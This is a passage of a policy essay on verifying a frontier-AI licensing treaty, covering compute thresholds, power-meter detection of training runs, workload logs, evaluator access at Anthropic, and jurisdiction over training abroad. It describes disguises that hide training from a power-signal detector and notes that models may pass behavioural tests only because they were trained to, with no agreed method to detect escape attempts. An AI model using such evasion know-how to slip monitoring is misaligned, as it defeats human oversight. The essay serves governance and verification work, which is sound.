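> 10,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second
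>
> 10²⁶ operations ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸ per second) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days

A site at the satellite limit would thus need most of a year to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's frontier law. During that time, an employee might disclose the run, an electricity company might ask questions, or the developer might fall behind its competitors.

But better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the improvement at about sixfold a year. If that continued, a year later the same site could reach the same capability in about 48 days, or the developer could take the full 290 days and use far fewer chips.

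| | Operations needed for the same capability | Time with 10,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 290 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁶ | 290 days | 10,000 |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 48 days | 1,700 |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 8 days | 280 |

A treaty that kept its threshold at 10²⁶ would therefore stop covering this capability almost immediately. If the parties lowered the threshold, they would soon have to look for sites that satellites can't distinguish from ordinary buildings. ControlAI's proposed compute licence already starts at 10¹⁷ operations per second, or only about 100 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail as thresholds fall. Monitoring chips whose location the state already knows becomes more expensive but not inherently less reliable.

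The sixfold figure is uncertain. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measured the gains directly by training small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Multiplying the two gives about 44 over six years, slightly less than a doubling of efficiency each year. At that rate, the 290-day run would still take about 150 days after one year and 80 after two.

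Their experiments, however, went no higher than 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times less than the run in the example, and did not cover the later stages of training. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. Patel and Han may therefore have underestimated progress at the frontier. For the same reason, a developer confined to a small hidden site would probably not get the full benefit of such improvements. The true rate for such a site could lie between the two estimates, but even at the lower one, the parties would have to revise their threshold every year or two.

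A treaty would also need to specify how it counts operations of different precision, because chips work faster with shorter, less precise numbers. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The example assumes 16-bit arithmetic, but with 8-bit arithmetic the developer could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 145 days.

### Are frontier models already below the threshold?

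In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If he is right, a site at the satellite limit would have enough computing power to train some recent frontier models within a year.

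His figure would be misleading if it covered only pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success, and this can take a great deal of compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure does include reinforcement learning.

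Kaplan's claim covers only "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, notes that Anthropic's largest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more chips. The figure is for training a model, and there is no reason to think it includes all the experiments from which Anthropic learned to train one with so few chips. Another company with the same number of chips but without Anthropic's methods, data and staff could not expect the same result.

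backslashN calls the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. That is the right question for setting a threshold, and nobody can answer it from compute figures alone. If only the very largest models are dangerous enough to need a licence, 10²⁶ might do for the moment. If a typical Claude model of 2026 is dangerous enough, the threshold is already too high.

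The disclosure also shows how poorly outsiders can estimate compute. Kaplan writes that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. After reading Kaplan's figure, Nesov cut his estimate of the compute used to train Anthropic's Opus 4 models from about 50,000 H100s' worth to about 25,000. An error that large could easily lead a regulator to misjudge whether a developer had crossed a licensing threshold. The regulator would need the developer's own records and a way to check them.

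### The work the chips do

Electricity use may help show whether the chips in a known data centre are training a model or answering customers' questions. In an ordinary training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, which uses less power, so the site's power draw rises and falls about once a second. Customers' questions arrive at different times and usually produce no such pattern.

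Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote a program that looks for this rhythm in readings from a meter on the site's power supply. The rhythm of a real run drifts, for example when a chip overheats, so the program uses a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency changes. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Household and business meters often record only every 15 or 30 minutes, so billing records would be too infrequent to show the rhythm. The state would have to install its own meter and protect it from tampering.

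In simulations, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of cases where the site was serving customers. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency instead of following the drift found 98% of runs with a perfectly steady rhythm, but only 23% when the rhythm wandered moderately.

Kimpson and colleagues then assumed that the operator knew exactly how the program worked and tried to avoid detection. They tested eight kinds of disguise at various strengths. In 43 of the 46 combinations, the program still caught at least 95% of runs within five minutes. The best disguise hid up to 73% of five-minute windows, but frontier training takes weeks or months, so the verifier has many more chances to detect it. Over a full day, the program caught 87% of the runs that used this disguise and raised a false alarm on about one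 innocent site in a thousand.

Running the test longer might not catch the rest. Of 200 simulated runs with the best disguise, 26 were not flagged within the day. For 25 of those, the evidence did not build up on average, so the test would probably never have flagged them.

However, in small training experiments, the disguise required 93% more compute to produce an equally good model. Another form of it required 267% more and still failed within six hours in every simulated run. If the 93% figure held for large models, the run in the earlier example would take about 560 days instead of 290. That delay might deter a company racing its competitors, though perhaps not for long, because a sixfold improvement in efficiency would shorten the disguised run to about 93 days.

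All these detection rates come from simulated power readings. Kimpson and colleagues based the training signal on published measurements, but they had to build their own model of the power used to serve customers and have not tried the detector on a real data centre with many chips. They measured the overhead of hiding with a 30-million-parameter model, which is tiny by frontier standards, and other disguises might add less overhead. The detector covers only training in which the chips work in step. Ordinary equipment and some legitimate customer work can produce a similar rhythm in power use, so an alarm would justify an inspection but not a penalty.

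Sensors closer to the chips have had some success on real hardware. In an experiment cited by Kimpson and colleagues, Gargiulo and Kulp used a probe on a chip's power cables to distinguish training from other work with 97% accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari used readings from the chip itself and reached 98.2%, but this fell to between 43% and 87% when operators disguised the most difficult workloads. Either method would require the state to have much more intrusive access, and the second would also require it to trust readings from hardware the operator controls.

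A licensing system faces a more basic difficulty, because frontier developers are allowed to train models. A power meter would be useful at a site that a company has declared it uses only to serve customers. At a research site, it would detect training almost every day, but it could not distinguish a licensed run from an unlicensed one beside it or reliably measure how many operations either had used. A developer could also split its work across several sites, perhaps in different countries. To know whether a particular run had crossed the threshold, the state would need records of what the chips were doing.

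### The company's records

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log every workload, including its chip-hours, who ran it, what kind of work it was and which model it used. Their main aim is to support a slowdown in AI research, but a licensing authority could use the same logs to add up the compute that went into a model.

Dean and Larsen admit that their basic version would not hold up against a company with strong reasons to cheat. They think extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, but that is still a lot of a large developer's compute. For a company with a million H100s, it would be 60,000 chips, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in about 48 days on the assumptions used earlier. Auditors would therefore have to trace individual workloads as well as check that the totals roughly agreed.

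Complete logs would also cover work that never becomes a large training run. Developers use much of their compute for experiments on how to train the next model better. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that growth in this research compute has been an important cause of Anthropic's recent progress. In the model he uses, software progress depends on research labour to the power of 0.55 and research compute to the power of 0.45, so doubling compute while labour stays the same raises the rate of progress by about 37%. The exact exponents are debatable, though he argues that his conclusion does not depend on them. If he is broadly right, a company could improve its methods a great deal through experiments that each fall below the licensing threshold.

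### The model

Even with perfect records of compute, a state could not determine what a model can do. It could not determine this from pretraining loss either, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use loss among other measurements to set common limits on their progress. Kaplan replied that loss is an excellent research tool but leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning.

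The omission can be large. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives Kaplan's example of three successive Claude Sonnet models that had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but a lower score, 137 to 149. The comparison is imperfect, since companies measure loss on different text and the capability tests used different settings. But a regulator that relied on loss would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above o3.

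According to Radar Digital, the evaluation group METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Measures of capability have not sped up as much, and researchers disagree about why. Kaplan also warns that limiting only pretraining could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks.

The state therefore has to get access to the model itself and test it. If a developer uses a model only internally, outsiders may not know that it exists. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world cannot currently see what happens inside AI companies. It proposes regular figures on how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee those systems, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also plans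 to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early example of what such access can achieve. METR used internal evidence to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research, which it could not have done from public information. But Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material, but readers could not check much of the reasoning.

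A licensing authority could insist on seeing everything, as bank supervisors generally can, and keep trade secrets confidential. It would still face the other difficulty METR encountered, that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even the researchers at METR and Anthropic who had seen the evidence remained quite uncertain about what to conclude from it as a whole. Tests of a model's dangerous capabilities are similarly hard to interpret.

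| | What a state can see from outside | What it needs access or company records to see | What measurements may leave uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space mission | The launch and usually the orbit | The satellite's condition and remaining fuel | Whether the operator will manage to dispose of it safely |
| Seabed mine | The ship and its position | The area mined and the spread of sediment | How far seabed life will recover |
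| Frontier AI | Large data centres and the owners of most chips | Whether the chips are training, the compute used in each run, and the results of tests on the model | Everything the model can do and how it will behave in use |

A state that licenses a known developer can get the information in the middle column by making access a condition of the licence. It could require the company to declare its sites and chips, accept meters, keep auditable logs and let officials test models before internal use. If the company refused, the state could withhold permission to train. These conditions would not reveal a developer that had never applied for a licence and used a site too small or too well hidden to find. Without a right to inspect, foreign governments would have only the information in the left-hand column and whatever their intelligence agencies could add.

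## Are a few large developers easier to supervise?

A regulator that licensed frontier developers would have few companies to supervise. In 2024 Belfield expected that international rules would need to cover only the five to ten biggest companies, because training runs would soon cost billions of dollars. Khan's commentary on OpenAI's plan put the number of frontier labs at roughly five in June 2026.

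The industry also has few suppliers. Belfield counts only one to three companies at many steps of the chip supply chain, compared with six to 59 manufacturers for each type of equipment that nuclear exporters control. A few very large companies, such as Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, own much of the world's stock of AI chips. Belfield would use this concentration as leverage by letting a company build up the chips for a frontier training run only if it accepted oversight.

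Space and seabed regulators have more organizations to supervise than a regulator of frontier AI developers would. The 31 seabed exploration contracts that Reece Thomas counted belong to about twenty contractors, several of them government agencies. A few dozen companies and agencies launch rockets into orbit, although SpaceX accounts for about half of all launches. Hundreds of companies operate satellites.

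But each AI developer takes more work to supervise than a seabed contractor, which may explore the same area for fifteen years. Belfield expected frontier training runs only once or twice a year, yet Anthropic released three versions of its top model, Claude Fable, between June and November 2026. Even if some were upgrades rather than new training runs, a regulator would have had to decide each time whether the model had changed enough to need new approval.

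### Will the list stay short?

The list could grow quickly if other companies can soon match the leaders. The lag between open-weight and closed models gives a rough idea of how soon. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding the first publicly available closed model to reach the best open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

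Other measures give a similar or somewhat longer lag. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity, one of the areas that worry governments most. All these figures compare released models. As Raschka notes, developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the leaders' head start is probably longer.

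How this affects the number of licensees depends on whether the threshold is set by capability or by training compute. Suppose the treaty's parties had decided in August 2025 to require a licence for any model as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5. Less than six months later, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored 148 on Epoch's capability index against 150 for GPT-5, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about an eleventh of its figure for GPT-5, which it labels speculative. Under a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, Moonshot would not have needed a licence. Nor would DeepSeek or Z.ai, two other Chinese developers whose open-weight models from late 2025 took between 4 and 5 × 10²⁴ operations by Epoch's estimates.

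The parties could lower the threshold to cover these companies, but that would lengthen the list. It is hard to say by how much, but Interconnects AI, a newsletter on open models, counts four substantial providers of closed models and describes the open-weight market as far more crowded. If the parties instead kept raising the threshold to cover only the leaders, the list would stay short, but companies a few months behind could train without permission.

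The second policy makes sense only if a capability becomes less dangerous once the leading developers have had it for a while. That may be partly true of hacking, since companies can use the first models to find and fix flaws in their software before others get similar models. It is much less plausible for biological weapons, because a few months is too little time to develop and stockpile vaccines.

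The number of companies matters less when a developer publishes its weights, because anyone with enough hardware can retrain the model. A state that supervised five closed developers perfectly would therefore control a new capability for perhaps three to seven months, unless it or another state could also stop open-weight developers from publishing. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the United States debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

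Few developers are at the frontier at any given moment, but a treaty shouldn't assume that only a few will be able to reach any fixed level of capability. Chip manufacturing is likely to stay concentrated for longer, because a new chip factory takes years to build. Belfield acknowledged that his proposals would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread training across distant sites.

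### Can a state learn enough from inside?

While there are only a few leading developers, a state could afford to put inspectors inside each one. METR came close to this in its study of Anthropic from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included about fifteen staff interviews. That is roughly half a year's work for one person. A government could easily pay for that at five companies, and for many similar studies, if it could find people to do the work.

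METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and found that the public version understated how much AI had accelerated the company's research. According to the public version, AI had sped up research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate was a speedup of just below two times, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's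 own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The small difference between 1.97 and 2 mattered because Anthropic had set itself a warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A regulator who read only the public report would have had little reason to ask whether they had.

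This is good evidence that access works, but it also shows how much depended on Anthropic's consent. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check, midway through, of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. The company also insisted on the redactions that METR disclosed.

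Governments have not been able to obtain the redacted material by asking for it. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, requested the full report in November. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf, but accepted that the omissions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title, answered that the risk of helping competitors was a reason not to publish the evidence, but not a reason to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for it by 11 December. Byrne's argument seems right, but he could only request evidence that a licensing authority could require.

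Britain's AI Security Institute has much more expertise than a parliamentary committee, but it too relies on developers' consent. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). In December, a British minister told Parliament that the institute continues to test the world's most capable models before deployment (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Both reports can be true, because companies can decide which models to submit under a voluntary arrangement.

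### Could private evaluators do the state's job?

Developers have begun to give private evaluators more access. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that METR's researchers would get access to Anthropic's internal systems similar to what its employees have. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

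Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared evaluators like METR to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is too small and too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take back. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. One member of the team that assessed Anthropic discussed a role with the company and declined its job offer. METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

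Gyges wrote before the November findings, which suggest that METR is more willing to criticise developers than he feared. METR (2026) had already concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company relied on a poorly designed staff survey. But his point about authority still holds. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. A bank supervisor doesn't have this worry, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

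A state can let private bodies carry out inspections and still be responsible for them. Most countries that register ships let private classification societies survey them, even though shipowners pay the societies. Under the main treaty on safety at sea, the state must still guarantee that the surveys are complete. An AI treaty could similarly let evaluators such as METR or Apollo do the technical work, provided that the state set the scope, received the unredacted results and could act on them. Under present agreements, the developer and the evaluator settle the scope between them and no state has a right to the full results, so a government that only read the published reports would not be supervising the developer.

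The government might do better to employ the evaluators itself. Khan thinks that with about five labs to assess, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a new private industry. Governments already have classified intelligence and experts on biological and nuclear weapons, though she says they lack access to models, the latest testing methods and the developers' talent. A licence would give the government access to models immediately. Acquiring the methods and talent would take money and time, and the government would have to compete for staff with the companies it supervised.

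Neither kind of inspector could yet follow a settled procedure. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "auditing" is premature because no agreed method exists for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model can do well on tests of its behaviour merely because it was trained to pass them. She wants companies to publish more of their evidence so that researchers can develop such methods. Even a state that can see all the evidence itself therefore has a reason to be careful about secrecy, since few outsiders could improve its inspectors' methods without that evidence.

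### Can a state be strict with a company it needs?

The United States buys AI from companies it might have to refuse a licence, and it has already had a dispute with one of them, Anthropic. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

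In this case, the government treated a company it depended on very severely for insisting on limits to the use of a model, which a safety regulator might well have welcomed. The usual fear is that a state will be too lenient with such a company. If the same government had also controlled Anthropic's licence to train, it could have threatened to withhold the licence until the company dropped its limits. Other states would have found it hard to tell whether safety was the real reason for a refusal. Published criteria, written reasons and appeals to a court would help, though the two rulings show that judges can disagree about whether a government is protecting security or retaliating.

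Dependence can also come from personal ties. In Britain, Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, took a global lobbying role with Anthropic and planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the Commons science committee called this a clear conflict of interest. ARIA doesn't regulate Anthropic, but a licensing authority would recruit from the same small group of experts.

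In China, a regulator might not be able to act independently of the Communist Party. Chinese officials can be strict when the leadership wants them to be. In November 2020 they stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, the country's largest financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. But they may be unable to stop a company that the leadership wants to succeed. Local governments are also a problem because they compete for successful companies. During China's campaign against air pollution in the 2010s, some local officials protected factories by under-reporting emissions, until the central government sent its own inspectors.

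Launch regulators face a similar difficulty with SpaceX. American law requires the FAA both to license commercial launches and to promote them, and NASA and the Pentagon rely heavily on the company's rockets. In 2024 the FAA proposed fines of $633,009 for alleged licence violations, a trivial sum for SpaceX. In June 2025 President Trump threatened to cancel Elon Musk's government contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire Dragon, then the only American spacecraft regularly taking astronauts to the International Space Station, but withdrew the threat within hours.

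A state can more easily suspend one developer's licence if two or three others can do the same work. NASA had no ready replacement for SpaceX's Dragon, whereas the Pentagon could turn from Anthropic to OpenAI or Google. A regulator therefore has some reason to prefer five frontier developers to one, even though one would be easier to inspect.

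## Which state is responsible when the company and the computers are in different countries?

No state has sovereignty over outer space or the deep seabed, so the drafters of the space and seabed treaties could not make a local government responsible for a company. Instead, they based responsibility on the company's nationality, who controls it, or who launched the object. Apart from a few experimental chips in orbit, every data centre is in some country, whose government can pass laws governing it, send in inspectors and, if necessary, cut off its electricity.

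A treaty on the space or seabed model would oblige states to use powers they already have. Thailand can already regulate data centres in Thailand, and China can already regulate Chinese companies, but neither has to. The International Court of Justice held in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949 that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. That duty is much weaker than a duty to license training runs, and it applies only when a government knows of the danger, which it seldom will if it never checks.

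The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bases states' duties on both territory and nationality. Each member must prohibit everyone on its territory from making chemical weapons and must extend its criminal law against making them to its citizens abroad. It must also declare certain chemical plants, including private ones, and admit international inspectors. An AI treaty could borrow space law's duty to authorize and supervise, and apply it to activities on a state's territory as well as those of its nationals abroad.

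A duty to supervise is easier to enforce for AI developers than for satellite operators, because data centres are on a state's territory and officials can enter them. But the duty is harder to assign when a company from one country trains a model in another. Both governments then have some power over the training run, and each may assume that the other is supervising it.

### The available tests

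The simplest test is the company's nationality, but there is more than one way to define that. In the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970, the International Court of Justice looked to the country where a company was incorporated and had its registered office. Under that test, the parent companies of Alibaba and Tencent belong to the Cayman Islands, a British territory, although their executives run them from Hangzhou and Shenzhen. A treaty could avoid this mismatch by using the location of the company's actual headquarters.

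Under seabed law, if a company has the nationality of one state but another state or its nationals effectively control it, both states must sponsor it. The same rule for AI would make both Britain and the United States responsible for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and belongs to the Californian company Alphabet. In practice the Seabed Authority has applied the rule less strictly, accepting Nauru as the only sponsor of NORI, whose parent company is Canadian. The convention doesn't define effective control, and lawyers disagree about whether it means ownership or a government's legal authority over the company.

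Space law offers four ways to become a launching state, and each has a rough equivalent in AI training:

- **Launching the object.** A government would qualify if it trained the model itself.
- **Procuring the launch.** A company's home state would qualify if the company rented the computers, provided that its purchase counted as the state's own, as most lawyers think it does for launches.
- **Providing the territory.** The state where the data centre stands would qualify.
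- **Providing the facility.** A state that owned a data centre in another country would qualify, much as Italy did when it launched satellites from its own platforms off the coast of Kenya.

A host state could weaken its power over data centres on its territory by letting foreign law govern them or by limiting its officials' access. Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia keeps copies of government databases in a Luxembourg data centre that local officials may not enter without Estonia's consent. In 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would let foreign law govern some data centres in the kingdom. If AI developers trained models in such places, the host would have given up the control that makes location a useful basis for assigning responsibility.

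All launching states are jointly liable, so a victim can claim the full amount from any of them. But joint liability doesn't determine which state should inspect the satellite. The Registration Convention of 1975 is more helpful here because it requires states that jointly launch an object to agree on which one will register it, and that state keeps jurisdiction over the object in orbit.

### What went wrong with Swarm

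It was easy to identify a responsible state when Swarm Technologies' satellites were launched from India in 2018 after an American regulator had refused permission. Swarm was an American company, so the United States had to authorize and supervise it. India was a launching state because its space agency launched the rocket from Indian soil. On the prevailing view, the United States was also a launching state despite the refusal, because Swarm had bought the launch.

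The tests identified two states, but neither stopped the launch. The space treaties do not expressly require a launching country to ask whether a foreign satellite has its home state's approval. If India had refused to load any satellite without proof of a licence, Swarm's would have stayed on the ground.

A data centre operator could ask a developer for the same proof before a training run. The operator would also have more chances to correct a mistake than a launch company does, because a training run lasts weeks or months and can be stopped at any time, while a satellite is out of reach within minutes of launch.

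### Moonshot and the chips in Thailand

On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, of breaking American export rules. ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes him as saying that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s, an advanced Nvidia chip, and had "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models". He made the accusation days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, and the press connected the two. But in the quoted sentence he described training only as the likely purpose and did not name K3.

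Very little of this is publicly established. Chow (2026) reports in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Moonshot did release K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Chow adds that Kratsios gave no evidence for a separate claim that Moonshot had trained K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. The supposed supplier in Thailand is unknown. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment at the time, and the Chinese foreign ministry responded by objecting to the politicisation of trade and technology.

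Documents that Bloomberg obtained in November show Moonshot agreeing in August to rent 32 servers with banned Nvidia chips in Qingyang, a city in western China, according to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026). Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the servers' owner. Even if the documents are genuine, they cannot explain how Moonshot trained K3, which it released in July, before the agreement. The deal would also cover only 256 chips, at the usual eight per server.

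Suppose, purely for the sake of argument, that Moonshot did train K3 on rented chips in Thailand. The tests would then give these results:

| Test | Responsible state | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality, by headquarters | China | Its officials cannot enter a Thai data centre without Thailand's consent |
| Effective control | Probably China | A treaty would have to say how to count foreign investors |
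| State that launches | None | No government trained the model |
| State that procures | China, if Moonshot's purchase counts as China's | China may not have known about the purchase |
| State that provides the territory | Thailand | Its officials may not know who rents the chips or why |
| State that provides the facility | Thailand, or another state if it owned the data centre | Nobody has publicly identified the owner |

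Together, China and Thailand would have had all the power they needed. China could have questioned Moonshot's staff and examined the model, and Thailand could have inspected the chips or shut them down. But no treaty required either country to take these steps or to tell the other what it knew.

Such arrangements appear to be common. Many Chinese companies train their models abroad and then run them at home, according to *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an August 2026 article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing on the growing risks of renting compute in South-East Asia. Training needs the most advanced chips, which are scarce in China. In the Malaysian state of Johor, contracted data-centre capacity has grown from less than 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300 megawatts.

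The host could also be in Europe. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* relays a CNBC report from November that Moonshot was negotiating with at least one European data centre for 8,000 or more chips. Moonshot mainly wanted the chips to run its models but was also interested in using them for training.

### How the United States became involved

None of the tests in the table makes the United States the responsible state. The American government has a different kind of power over such a run, because its export law applies to Nvidia's chips wherever they go. In space law, a country that only supplies a satellite's components is not a launching state.

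When Kratsios made his accusation, that power had a large gap. China could not freely import the most advanced chips, but Chinese companies could lawfully rent them in another country (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). Caijing lists exceptions, such as when the renter is on an American blacklist or when a shell company hides the real customer. So even if Moonshot did use chips in Thailand, that may have been legal, but the gap would not cover acquiring the servers without a licence.

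Congress has considered closing the gap by statute. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the *Remote Access Security Act* by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let the Commerce Department control foreigners' use of American technology over a network, as it already controls physical exports, where that use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It has not become law and was still before the Senate Banking Committee in August.

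The administration issued its own rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on 19 November 2026. As an "interim final rule", it already binds companies, but the public can comment until 19 January 2027 and the government may still revise it.

Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to a company with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those places. A data centre that starts serving such a customer later also needs a licence. A centre that was already serving one has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

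The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores nearly 16,000, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. On the assumptions used earlier, that many chips would take a little over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations. The rule can apply to customers far too small for satellites to find because it relies on the data centre's operator to know who they are.

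The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also puts pressure on host states. Chip exports to Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, because the bureau sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The US government will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or tighter controls on chips.

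For a treaty drafter, the most useful part is the duty on exporters and data centres to find out who directly or indirectly owns their customers, because a safety treaty would need the same information. But the rule is less than three weeks old, so there is no evidence yet that data centres can reliably obtain it. The bureau's authority is also uncertain. Stanciuc pointed out in August that the bureau had built its powers around the movement of physical goods, and that it was unclear whether it could police cloud deals. The rule is meant to avoid this problem by regulating the supply and transfer of chips to the data centre. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier deals contestable.

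The rule also doesn't make anyone responsible for safety. Under the new restriction on remote access, an American company could train a dangerous model in a Thai data centre without needing a licence, while a careful Chinese company could be refused one. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) warns that the exemption could give American cloud companies an advantage over other operators in Thailand. A host state might reasonably see this as trade policy and be reluctant to cooperate.

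The rule has quickly affected supply. Thailand Business News' *Washington Chip Curbs Freeze Global Server Shipments* (2026) reports that Nvidia told its server suppliers to halt shipments while it adapted. This shows how much power a chip supplier has, but only over countries that need its chips. Caijing reports that the Chinese company Sugon unveiled a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made chips in July. If such clusters prove good enough for frontier training, American export law will have much less influence over where Chinese companies train.

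### A run in several countries

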